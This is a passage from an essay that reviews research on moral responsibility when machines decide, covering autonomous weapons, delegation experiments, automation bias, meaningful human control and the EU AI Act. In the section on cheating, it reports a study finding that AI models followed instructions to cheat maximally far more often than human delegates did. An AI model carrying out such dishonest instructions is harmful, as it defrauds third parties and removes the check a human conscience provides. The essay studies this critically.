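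Like Simpson and Müller, Heller takes seriously the objection that these weapons could make war more common. Voters in democracies dislike losing their own soldiers, and experiments in two Western countries found that they also support military action less as more foreign civilians die. Weapons that spared both groups would remove two of the main reasons for staying at peace. Horowitz mentions a similar fear that drones make war too "easy" for political leaders. But a leader who starts a war because she expects few deaths isn't necessarily offloading responsibility, since she may feel fully responsible for the war and think it was worth fighting.

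### Killing as a routine

Supporters of autonomous weapons often point out that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage or fear, which a machine doesn't feel. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, accept this but argue that some of the worst killing in history was calm and well organised. They think autonomous weapons make killing of this kind more likely.

Renic and Schwarz rely on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three ways in which people lose their inhibitions against violence. An authority approves the killing, so people feel that the decision is not theirs. The work becomes a routine of small tasks, so they rarely have reason to ask whether it is right. And they stop seeing the victims as human. Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to strengthen all three. Software that seems more intelligent than its users can become an authority, even for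 a general who has no superior present.

One of their examples is the Vietnam War, in which the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, measured progress by the number of enemy dead. An American medic recalled that the body count gave soldiers an incentive to kill and wrecked their values. Another example is the US drone programme. Officials first justified it as a way to kill confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but the standard slipped as strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that the programme had begun to create "the illusion that it is not war". According to an American intelligence source, analysts eventually called a target a "selector" instead of using his name.

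Neither case involved an autonomous weapon, so both show that an organisation can dull people's consciences without one, but not that handing the decision to a machine would make this worse. Renic and Schwarz also begin with a man whose conscience was not dulled, Claude Eatherly, a US Air Force pilot who suffered immense guilt over his fairly minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima. They also note that close to half the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan came from people misidentifying their targets, a problem that better machines might reduce.

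But they do help to explain the evidence about drone pilots. In a footnote, they say that the dehumanisation in the drone programme was mainly among policymakers, and that many accounts of drone use describe psychological strain and a sense of intimacy with the target. If so, we can learn little from the pilots' distress about the people who chose their targets. This fits Horowitz's view that the risk of offloading is greatest at the planning level, and studies of pilots can't rule that risk out.

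### When software suggests the targets

Horowitz expected his first two levels to matter most in the years after 2016. In 2023, Heller listed Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh as places where armed forces had attacked with weapons that have a fully autonomous mode. By then, both sides in Ukraine were also using drones with such a mode, though it is unclear whether they used them without supervision. Most of these weapons are munitions, the level that worries Horowitz least.

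Renic and Schwarz describe a US plan to link the sensors and weapons of all its armed services and its allies in a single network. Some defence officials expect future wars to require decisions within hours, minutes or even seconds, whereas analysing a situation and issuing orders now takes days. In 2021, General John Murray asked an audience at a military academy whether a human could make 100 separate decisions about which robots in an attacking swarm to shoot, and whether a human was even necessary.

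An army can act faster without giving software command of a war by having the software list targets and an officer approve each one. On Horowitz's definition, such software is only an input to human judgment, so it falls outside his third category.

In 2012, Asaro described a poorly trained person who sits in front of a screen, checks a stream of targets, and presses a button to authorise each attack. If she has too little time or information, he wrote, she may be "no better than an automaton". He therefore argued that a human decision counts only if the person has time to think, suitable training and enough information, and has to answer for the decision.

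An officer who reviews 480 targets in an eight-hour shift has one minute for each. A minute may be enough to confirm that a picture shows a tank, but it is not enough to find out why a man keeps visiting a certain house. If the software flagged him for those visits, whether he should be killed may depend on why he made them.

Whether software is an adviser or a planner therefore depends on how people use it. It is advising the officer if she asks for more evidence and rejects some targets, but if she approves everything because she has no other choice, the software is selecting the targets, whatever the regulations call it. Horowitz took comfort in the thought that armies won't want to give up control, but lengthening the list of targets could cause them to lose much of it in this way without deciding to.

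This would not prove that the officer was offloading. She might approve every target and still lie awake thinking about them, or approve every target because the software is nearly always right. To find out, we would need to know how often she catches its mistakes, and who she thinks made the decision when she misses one.

The officer may also be less to blame than the people who arranged her work. Asaro says that we tend to hold people less responsible for decisions they make under such pressure, though they remain accountable, and that it is irresponsible to design a system that puts them in this position. Tracing would place much of the blame for a wrongful killing on whoever decided that a minute was enough. But that person can also offload responsibility by saying that an officer approved every strike, while she says that the software chose the targets. Each may sincerely believe that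 someone else made the decision.

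## Do people feel less responsible, and get blamed less, when a machine decides?

Horowitz's fear depends on the claim that people feel less responsible for a decision once a machine has taken part in it. Economists and psychologists have tested this on ordinary people, mostly with small sums of money. Some measured behaviour, such as how often people cheat, and some asked people how responsible they felt. These measures can give different results, because someone might cheat more through a machine just because it is less awkward, and still feel entirely responsible.

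### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid 597 people in the United States to report ten rolls of a die. Participants earned 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two, and so on, so lying could earn them more. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a simple program report for them, which they instructed in one of three ways.

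| How people reported the rolls | Who counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves. | Those whose reports all matched the rolls | About 95% |
| They told the program what to report for each number. | Those who asked for the true number every time | About 75% |
| They chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. | Those who chose the accurate set | About 50% |
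| They set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". | Those who chose "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

The last figure partly reflects how the researchers counted. Only one of the seven dial positions was honest, so people who set the dial at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. But their choices clearly weren't random. Between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as they could, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release about the study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Random choice would have produced one in six. The pattern also held when the researchers compared the numbers people reported instead of counting honest participants.

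In a second experiment, with 801 people, those who were offered the program could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. About half used the program, and they cheated about as much as the people in the first experiment, who had no choice. People were no more likely to use the program when the dial or the examples gave them a better excuse, although the researchers had expected them to be. People seem to have taken advantage of an excuse when they had one, but not to have chosen the program in order to get one.

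Köbis and colleagues think a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without having to spell it out. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to write "report a six when I roll a two". People probably knew the dial would make the program lie, but minded what the setting was called. *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, a follow-up by Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, found that explaining which instruction would produce which behaviour did not reduce cheating, but changing the wording did. In *Tempted to cheat*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Köbis gives the example that people are less likely to misuse a setting called "maximize cheating" than one called "maximize profit".

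People seem to be protecting their self-image more than blaming the machine. A person can tell herself that she only asked for profit and still not think the program is responsible for anything. Participants' answers about how guilty and how responsible they felt also showed no clear pattern. The experiments therefore show that people are less honest when they act through a machine, but not that they feel less responsible.

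It is also unclear how much depends on the delegate being a machine. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary English, once for another person and once for an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no evidence that people asked machines for more of it. In a later tax game, 695 people earned money by sorting numbers and owed the Red Cross 35% of whatever income was declared. On average, they wanted a human agent to declare 85% of their income and a machine to declare 83%. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small.

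The dial had a much bigger effect, but only people instructing a program used it. A manager can also give an employee a profit target and not ask how she intends to reach it. To know whether machines make this kind of cheating easier, we would need to see how people behave when they can set the same vague goals for a person.

Human and AI delegates differed far more in how they responded to dishonest instructions. Köbis and colleagues gave such instructions to 975 people in the die-roll game and 869 in the tax game. When asked to cheat as much as possible, these people complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though they could earn more by obeying. Four AI models released in 2023 or 2024 obeyed about 60% of the time in the tax game and 95% of the time in the die-roll game, though newer models may behave differently. The result suggests that delegating to a machine can be dangerous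 regardless of how anyone feels about it, because a person's conscience might stop a dishonest instruction that a machine would carry out.

### Sharing a selfish decision

Tontrup and Sprigman's experiment comes closer to testing moral offloading. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. This made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% of them chose it, and they gave significantly less than the others.

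People might give less through ChatGPT simply because it puts some distance between them and the recipient, or because it influences how much they decide to give. Tontrup and Sprigman therefore ran a control condition in which a plain computer program replaced ChatGPT and followed the same steps. The program creates the same distance, but hardly anyone would think it could share the responsibility. If people behave differently with ChatGPT than with the program, it is probably because they see ChatGPT as able to take on part of a decision.

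Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and the researchers found that generous people, who would normally give more, were more likely to do so than stingy ones. This fits the idea of offloading, because someone who feels no guilt about keeping the money has no reason to share it. Participants who attributed more responsibility to ChatGPT were also more likely to use it, though they may have adopted that view to justify a choice they had already made.

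Early results from another experiment point the other way. *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (RC Trust, 2026), a German research centre's report of a conference talk, describes work by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis on four games, with a planned 3,200 participants. In the game where one person divides money with another, people who delegated to an AI made more generous choices than people who decided for themselves. In the other three, where players choose whether to cooperate, delegating made them less cooperative.

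Terrucha and Köbis's participants fully controlled the AI by writing its rules or prompts, setting its goals or choosing its training data. Writing a rule for dividing money may make people think about what is fair, whereas having ChatGPT deliver the money may not. The participants also delegated more often after delegating had earned them more money. Some delegation that looks like an attempt to escape responsibility may therefore be an attempt to earn more.

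Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, measured both behaviour and felt responsibility. Two decision-makers jointly divided money, and in some pairs one of them was a machine. People felt no less responsible or guilty when their partner was a machine than when it was a person, and their choices hardly changed. But sharing a decision with another person may itself reduce felt responsibility, so people might still feel less responsible with a machine than they would deciding alone.

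### Handing over a hard choice

People also delegate decisions from which they have nothing to gain. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments in which 5,639 participants in total chose between two real donations: a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A for seven children. The researchers would donate the net unless the participant switched. Participants could also hand over the choice, but they would then never find out which donation was made. Some could hand it to an AI and others to another participant.

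In the first experiment, 17% of those who could delegate to an AI did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate to another person. Most of the 800 participants were students in Karlsruhe, but the difference also appeared in the second experiment, which used representative samples from Germany and the United States. In those samples, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to the person. It made no significant difference whether people were choosing which donation to make or which one to destroy.

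In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to a person said they wanted to hand over responsibility, but only 19% of those who delegated to the AI said so. The most common reason for delegating to the AI, given by 44% of that group, was that it would make a better decision.

These percentages mean that 27 of about 400 participants delegated to a person when they could, and 68 of about 400 delegated to the AI. Among those who delegated, 12 wanted to hand responsibility to the person and 13 wanted to hand it to the AI. But 30 thought the AI would decide better, and only 1 thought so of the other participant. Most of the extra delegation to the AI therefore came from people who said they trusted it, not from people who said they wanted to escape responsibility.

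The participants had little reason to trust the AI. The researchers had told them nothing about how it worked, and it was a neural network trained to imitate participants who had made the choice themselves. Hüholt and Szech suspect that some people talked themselves into believing in the AI because they wanted to delegate. They also cite research by Freisinger and Schneider, who gave people a fictional decision about layoffs. In interviews, relief from the burden of responsibility emerged as the main reason for delegating to an AI.

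The second experiment tested this suspicion by making the donation real for some people and imaginary for others.

| | Real donation | Imaginary donation |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated to the AI, when offered it | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| Delegated to a person, when offered one | 15.9% | 20.7% |
| Rating of AI's ability, out of 5, by those offered the AI | 2.81 | 2.63 |
| Rating of AI's ability, out of 5, by those offered a person | 2.47 | 2.47 |

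The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so the groups' opinions of AI should have been about the same to begin with. Yet people thought better of AI when they faced a real choice and could hand it to an AI. This is good evidence that some of them believed what suited them. But the effect was less than a fifth of a point, and even the highest average rating was below the middle of the scale.

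A real donation made people less keen to delegate to another person, which Hüholt and Szech had not expected. If people delegated simply to escape responsibility, it should have made them keener to delegate to a person as well as to an AI. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people feel a duty to decide for themselves when the alternative is another human being, and that an AI seems different enough to release them from that duty.

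Hüholt and Szech also asked people how responsible they felt, how responsible they wanted to be and how much of a duty they felt to decide. On a five-point scale combining the answers, people who delegated scored about 0.76 points lower than those who didn't, and those who delegated to the AI scored another 0.24 points lower. They note that people who already felt less responsible may have been more likely to delegate. Köbis and colleagues' first experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to delegate or decide, but it used die rolls, and the answers about responsibility showed no clear pattern.

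Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found in 2018 that people were strongly averse to giving an algorithm a task that affected someone else's pay. The task was mathematical, and people tend to think machines are good at mathematics, so distrust probably isn't the explanation. One difference is that a calculation has a right answer and the choice between the charities doesn't. People may think someone is careless for delegating a calculation she could do herself, but modest for delegating a dilemma. It may also matter that Gogoll and Uhl did their research before most people had used anything like ChatGPT.

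### When people want someone to punish

Even if the people who delegate don't feel responsible, others may still blame them. In 2016 John Danaher, who welcomes some responsibility gaps, warned of a "retribution gap", which arises when people want to see someone punished for a harm but nobody deserves it. He expects such gaps because he thinks people are naturally retributive and look for a culprit whenever they see harm.

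*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) discusses several ways blame might go wrong when a machine causes harm. People might punish an operator who took every precaution, making her a moral crumple zone. Or they might blame the machine and let off someone who was careless, which a manufacturer could encourage. And if courts keep refusing to punish anyone for harms that make people angry, the public may lose trust in the law.

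The philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld replies that a desire for retribution can't justify punishing anyone for what a machine did, and that we should learn to control that desire. He is right about justice, but the dangers Danaher describes come from how people will behave, and they would remain even if everyone agreed that people ought to behave better.

Kneer and Christen tested how people react by turning Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers into a short story. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs the soldiers instead. Half the participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and the other half read that it was an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". The researchers recruited 398 people in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept the answers of 307 after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly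 or were not native speakers. Participants rated the act and everyone's responsibility on seven-point scales.

Participants in Kneer and Christen's study thought the bombing equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but still gave it an average rating above the middle of the scale. Sparrow had written that people would "baulk" at calling a robot morally responsible, but apparently many don't. Participants held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI than when he had sent the human. This was true in all three countries. The average of the pilot's and the general's responsibility ratings was about the same whether the pilot was human or AI.

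This supports Danaher's claim that people don't dismiss the harm as an accident. But the participants rated responsibility, and nobody asked whether they wanted anyone punished. They may also have had good reason to hold the general responsible, rather than wanting a scapegoat. The story leaves out how carefully he tested the AI before sending it to war, so some participants may have assumed he was reckless.

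The story's description of the AI may have affected the answers too. *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024), a University of Essex press release, describes research on more than 400 people by the psychologist Rael Dawtry and his colleagues. In one scenario, an armed humanoid robot takes part in a raid on a terrorist compound, and its machine guns go off and kill a teenage girl. Participants blamed the robot more when the description made it sound more sophisticated, even though the outcome was the same. In other studies, people blamed fairly simple factory machines more when Dawtry called them "autonomous robots" rather than "machines".

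If a label can do this, some of the blame for Kneer and Christen's AI pilot may have come from the statement that it could make its own decisions, and a manufacturer might influence who gets blamed through its advertising. But this would help the manufacturer only if blaming the robot more meant blaming people less. That need not happen, since Kneer and Christen's participants blamed the robot and also held the general more responsible than before.

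### Do observers let delegators off?

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found that people sometimes do feel less responsible, and get blamed less, when a machine decides. Participants solved ten logic puzzles in five minutes. Each then chose whether her own answers or a delegate's would determine another player's earnings. The delegate was either another participant or an algorithm. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room, and showed participants its record. Afterwards, the other player could reward or punish the participant by raising or cutting her pay.

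When the delegate did badly, participants who had delegated to a machine were punished significantly less than those who had delegated to a person, but the type of delegate made no difference when it did well. Because real money was involved, this is stronger evidence than ratings of a story. Participants don't seem to have expected the difference, since they were not significantly more likely to delegate to a machine.

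Kneer and Christen say their results are consistent with this, because their participants held the general who sent an AI less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bombs himself. They also write that people tend to "partly exculpate" those higher up the chain of command when a machine is involved. But Feier and colleagues compared delegating to a machine with delegating to a person. On that comparison the two experiments had conflicting results, because Kneer and Christen's participants held the general more responsible when he delegated to the machine.

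The two tasks may explain the disagreement. A human pilot who decides to bomb surrendering soldiers has committed a terrible crime, so people blame him and put less blame on the general who sent him. They may blame a machine less than they would the pilot, and so blame the general more. Someone who gets a puzzle wrong has done nothing wicked, so there is little blame to shift. In that setting, people may feel that a machine's mistakes are harder to prevent than a person's. If this guess, based on two experiments, is right, observers will be more lenient towards people whose software makes ordinary mistakes than towards people whose software does something a human would go to prison for.

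Other research is also mixed. Feier and colleagues cite experiments in which observers found less fault with people who monitored an AI than with people who worked without one. But Gogoll and Uhl found that observers gave people a smaller reward for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a person. Hüholt and Szech describe a study by Dong and Bocian of decisions made jointly with an AI. People attributed more of the responsibility to the AI when they had done wrong themselves than when someone else had. An official who says that the system decided may therefore believe it sincerely without convincing others.

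### From 25 cents to life and death

To support Horowitz's fear, an experiment would have to show that a machine makes people feel less responsible and that they behave worse as a result. None of these experiments clearly shows both. Tontrup and Sprigman's comes closest, but its participants were dividing only $10. In the die-roll experiments, everyone saw the same ten rolls, which would have earned 35 cents if reported honestly. Reporting a six every time would have earned 60 cents, so nobody could gain more than 25 cents by lying. Some people may have cheated because they thought it too trivial to feel guilty about.

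Zoe Rahwan, one of the leaders of the research, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview that behaviour in the die-roll game predicts whether people dodge fares or use deceptive sales practices, and that behaviour in the tax game predicts whether they pay their taxes. This is a fair defence of the games as measures of dishonesty, but it doesn't show that a dial which raised cheating from 5% to 85% in a game would have a similar effect on people's tax returns.

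The games also resemble some jobs more than others. Someone who sets a dial to "maximize profit" is in much the same position as a manager who gives pricing software a target, or a commander who tells a planning system what to achieve. But a doctor who checks a program's reading of a scan has to decide whether to accept a result, without having told the program what she wants. If she accepts a wrong result, she may have trusted the program too much, which is called automation bias, and she may feel fully responsible when she finds out. The closest experiment to her situation is by Krügel and colleagues, who found, according to Hüholt and Szech, that people leave a machine's decision uncorrected when it benefits them. A doctor seldom benefits from missing a cancer, though accepting the program's reading may let her finish work sooner.

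Professionals also have more to lose than participants in an online experiment. A participant is anonymous and will never meet the person she has short-changed, while a doctor may have to face the patient's family and an official may have to face an inquiry. This could make professionals more careful, but it could also give them a much stronger motive for saying that the machine decided, since their decisions can ruin someone's life rather than leave someone 25 cents short. We can't tell from the experiments which effect is larger.

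These experiments are even further removed from what soldiers do. Kneer and Christen's participants judged a war crime in a short story and didn't have to decide whether to commit one. Tontrup and Sprigman found that generous people were more likely to involve ChatGPT, so conscientious soldiers might be the most tempted to let a machine decide. But their experiment was about keeping a few dollars, which is so unlike killing someone that the finding is only a reason to study soldiers. The studies of drone pilots' stress don't show how soldiers react when a machine decides, because those pilots fire the weapons themselves.

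Events outside the laboratory are suggestive but hard to interpret. Köbis and colleagues mention a rent-setting program, marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", that was involved in unlawful price fixing. The program resembles the dial, but we can't tell from this case whether the landlords felt less responsible or would have fixed prices anyway. After a self-driving car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, people attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death. Feier and colleagues see this as a possible sign of a retribution gap. The attackers may have wanted revenge, but they may also have been frightened of the cars or angry with the companies testing them on public roads.

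Most people may prefer not to delegate. In later studies by Köbis and colleagues, 74% of participants said, after trying both delegating and doing the work themselves, that they would rather do such tasks themselves in future. Rahwan concludes that designers should always give people that option. But people who use software in a hospital or a welfare office usually have not chosen it, and may not be free to work without it.

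## Does keeping a human in charge of the machine solve the problem?

The usual remedy for responsibility gaps and moral offloading is to keep a person in charge of the machine. If she can stop a bad decision, it seems fair to blame her for letting it through. Knowing she could be blamed should also make her take the decision seriously. Both arguments depend on what being in charge involves.

### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

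People who design and use autonomous systems often describe human oversight by the person's position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. The person may be *in the loop*, *on the loop*, or outside it, having set limits beforehand.

| Form of oversight | What the person does | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | She approves each action before it happens. | Enough time and information to judge each case |
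| On the loop | She watches the machine act and can stop it. | A sign that something is going wrong, and time to react |
| Setting limits | She decides where, when and for what purpose the machine may act. | Good knowledge of how it behaves in those conditions |

Having a person approve each action may give that person the least influence of any form of human control, even though it sounds like the strictest. A commander who lets a torpedo seek targets only in waters without civilian ships does more to protect civilians than an officer who approves hundreds of targets after a glance at each.

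### Tracking and tracing

Many governments and campaigners want weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", but they seldom explain what makes control meaningful. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. It adapts both from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person controls what she does if the process that leads her to act responds to reasons and is her own. Someone whose phobia keeps her indoors may see a good reason to go out and help a stranger but be unable to act on it. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but they are another person's.

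Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose an army wants to bomb a building only if no children are inside. The system would have to detect whether any children were there, and change its behaviour if the commander's reasons changed.

A system can have a good record and still fail at tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Most of the wolves had snow behind them, and the program was detecting the snow, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

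Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold her to account for those effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody meets both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap, though programmers who knew the limits and didn't make sure the commanders knew them may well be negligent.

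Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, though Asaro does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree in principle with Roorda that commanders can keep control by following proper targeting procedures before they launch a weapon, but they doubt that present procedures are enough. An official duty to assess the weapon doesn't make a general able to do it. She would have to judge whether the weapon could obey the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off in time.

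Control in this sense doesn't make a system good, either. If a commander knows that a weapon can't operate within the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, the commander has meaningful control of it and is guilty of a war crime.

The two conditions also don't guarantee that someone is to blame when things go wrong. No real system responds correctly every time, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for reliability. A commander who knows a weapon's error rate and accepts her part in its use is answerable for its errors. But, as with the cancer-screening program, she is to blame only if using it was a bad choice.

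### Ten seconds per case

Suppose a bank's software freezes accounts it classifies as stolen, and a supervisor has ten seconds to confirm or cancel each freeze. She handles 2,880 cases in an eight-hour shift. If she spent five minutes looking into one case in 20, those 144 cases alone would take 12 hours.

The bank wants to stop thieves while letting customers spend their own money. Its software reacts to large, sudden transfers abroad. Thieves often make these, but so do people paying for a parent's funeral overseas. The supervisor could tell the difference by phoning the customer, but in ten seconds she can only look at the amount and the destination, which the software has already taken into account. Without her, the bank would freeze almost exactly the same accounts, so she contributes almost nothing to tracking.

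She does little better on tracing. She may realise that customers will blame her, but she doesn't know what kinds of mistake the software makes. The programmers know, but they assume that she catches the mistakes. The manager who decided on ten seconds is the most likely to meet the condition, provided he knows how often the software is wrong and accepts that he must answer for it. Customers would then have the right person to complain to, but the software would still freeze the wrong accounts.

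### Speed, radio links and the pilot's screen

When Sparrow was writing his 2007 paper, the manager of the US Army's main robotics project assured him that a human would approve any decision to open fire. Sparrow thought this would avoid his dilemma only in the short to medium term. He expected faster missiles and aircraft to leave too little time for a human to make some decisions. The radio links between weapons and their overseers are also an obvious target, because an enemy could disable a whole robot force by jamming them. An army that keeps humans in the loop may therefore lose to one that doesn't, and once one country removes them, the others have a strong incentive to follow.

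These reasons are strongest in air combat and missile defence. They are much weaker for an attack on a house that analysts have watched for weeks, because a person has plenty of time to think and the army could wait for a working radio link.

Sparrow also argued that responsibility can be unclear even when a human fires the weapon. He described research on software that would combine a fighter pilot's radar and sensor data into moving icons, each marked as friend or foe, with its level of threat and likely path. If an icon is wrong and the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft, she made the decision, but she based it on information she couldn't check. A human radar operator could have misled her in the same way, but we could then ask whether the operator had been careless. If the software caused the error and its makers took every care, we have nobody to hold responsible, even though a human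 controlled the weapon.

### Trusting the machine too much

Even people with a real chance to catch a machine's mistake may fail to do so. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should have led them to question it. This bias contributed to the Patriot missile accidents of 2003, which killed three people. The automated identification system made errors, and the crews' organisation routinely relied on the automatic settings.

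Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how people use a machine's advice under time pressure. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Participants decided whether military aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had either 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten more aircraft with features hidden.

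In most rounds, participants then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure understates how readily they deferred, because it includes rounds where the advice agreed with them and gave them no reason to change. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the advice would have contradicted participants about half the time, so they may have deferred in as many as 46% of disagreements.

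Still, much of this reliance on advice may have been sensible. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, while guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer her own answer. The main measure also counted every switch, including those that corrected a mistake, so it measures how much people relied on advice but not how much of that reliance was bias.

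Reliance on AI varied with what people knew about it. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score, and estimated that the chance of people switching their answer after advice from an AI was 20% for those with the lowest scores, 25% for those with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The 16% figure is the least certain, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, while the top score was around 0.9.

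### Moral buffers and lost skills

An interface can affect how responsible people feel as well as what they decide. The engineer Mary Cummings uses the term "moral buffer" for the way an interface can distance people from the consequences of their actions and make them feel less responsible. The supervisor at the bank, for example, sees a freeze as a line on a list and never sees the customer who can't pay the undertaker. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Cummings when they argue that a legal duty to take responsibility isn't enough if commanders don't feel that the system's actions are their own.

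But drone pilots' sense of intimacy with their targets suggests that a screen can also bring people closer to what they do. Whether an interface is a moral buffer therefore depends on what it shows and how long people look at it.

Oversight may also get worse with time. In 2015, the philosopher Shannon Vallor warned of "moral deskilling", in which people get worse at making moral decisions because they no longer practise. Brian Patrick Green, director of technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, illustrates the idea with pilots, who he says use the autopilot for the uneventful parts of a flight but handle takeoff and landing themselves to maintain skills they may need in an emergency. Likewise, an official who has spent ten years approving a program's decisions may not know how to judge a hard case when the program fails. If most of her colleagues have done the same, few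 people may be left who can tell that it has failed.

This is plausible, but Green offers the comparison as an illustration and gives no measurements of moral skill. People also learn about right and wrong outside work, so an official could get worse at judging benefit claims and remain a thoughtful parent. But moral skill may be harder to maintain than flying in one respect, because a pilot who lands badly finds out at once, while an official who wrongly refuses a claim may never hear of it.

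### Someone to take the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers.

Suppose a bank's software freezes a traveller's account through an error nobody could have foreseen, and he misses an operation because he can't pay for it. Without a supervisor, an inquiry might find that nobody was to blame, and people could argue about what the bank owed him. But a supervisor confirmed the freeze, so the bank dismisses her and closes the case. She could no more have prevented the error than anyone else, so the responsibility gap remains, but her presence has hidden it.

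Blaming the person who pressed the button could also hide someone who really is to blame. If her manager knew that nobody could catch a common error in the ten seconds she had, an inquiry that stopped with her would miss him, and he would have no reason to give her successor more time.

A nominal supervisor can still be to blame. Van den Hoven argued, in earlier work that he and Santoni de Sio draw on, that before a pilot relies on an aircraft's automatic systems, he should check whether they will let him do what he ought to do. If he fails to check when he could have, he may be responsible for a collision that he can no longer prevent. The designers must make that check possible. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who realises that ten seconds is too short should speak up. If she would lose her job for doing so, the bank bears most of the blame for her silence.

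### What would make oversight real?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that all this counts only against bad oversight, and that better training, more time, real authority and better interfaces would fix it. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment offers some support. Among participants who had done poorly during practice, those with the least background in AI went from a wrong answer to a right one in only about half of the switches the researchers scored. They could have done as well by following the advice blindly, if it was right half the time. Those with the most background went from wrong to right in nearly 70% of theirs, which suggests they could tell some good advice from bad.

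People who are good at the task also seem better at judging when to trust the machine. Participants who got every practice round right switched about 20% of the time when told the AI had been extensively tested, but only 16% when told it was still being tested. Those who did badly in practice switched about as often in either case. Vallor's worry therefore has some practical importance, since a supervisor who never does the work herself may lose the skill that helps her decide when to trust the machine.

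But Horowitz and Kahn didn't train anyone, so their study doesn't show that a course would have the same effect as already knowing about AI. People who already know about AI may also differ in other ways, such as education. A short course might do harm, because people with a middling background relied on the AI most. Horowitz and Kahn chose members of the public partly because they saw no reason to expect military staff to do this task differently, but professionals who identify aircraft every day would presumably do better than chance.

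Participants in the experiment also gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, which many real supervisors don't do. Answering first might stop people from simply agreeing with the machine, though the experiment didn't compare it with seeing the machine's answer first.

Authority to overrule a machine can be compatible with speed. Airliners have collision avoidance systems that react in a split second, and pilots normally defer to them. But a pilot can override the system, and there are policies about when he should, for instance when the other pilot is obviously ignoring it, so he doesn't have to invent a justification in the middle of an emergency.

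Giving the supervisor more time is more expensive. At five minutes per case, she could review 96 cases a day instead of 2,880, so the bank would have to hire 29 more people or let the software decide most cases alone. The second option may be better than pretending that she reviews them all, because it would at least make clear that the manager is answerable for the rest. The bank could also test whether she is actually overseeing the software by slipping in cases with known errors and counting how many she catches.

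Even excellent human oversight can't catch errors that no human could detect, such as missing a tumour that doesn't show on the scan. It therefore leaves the responsibility gap open in the cases where Matthias's argument is strongest.

### The rules in late 2026

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output, and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing each case, and people who are aware of automation bias can still be affected by it.

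These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act doesn't cover systems that armies use only for military purposes.

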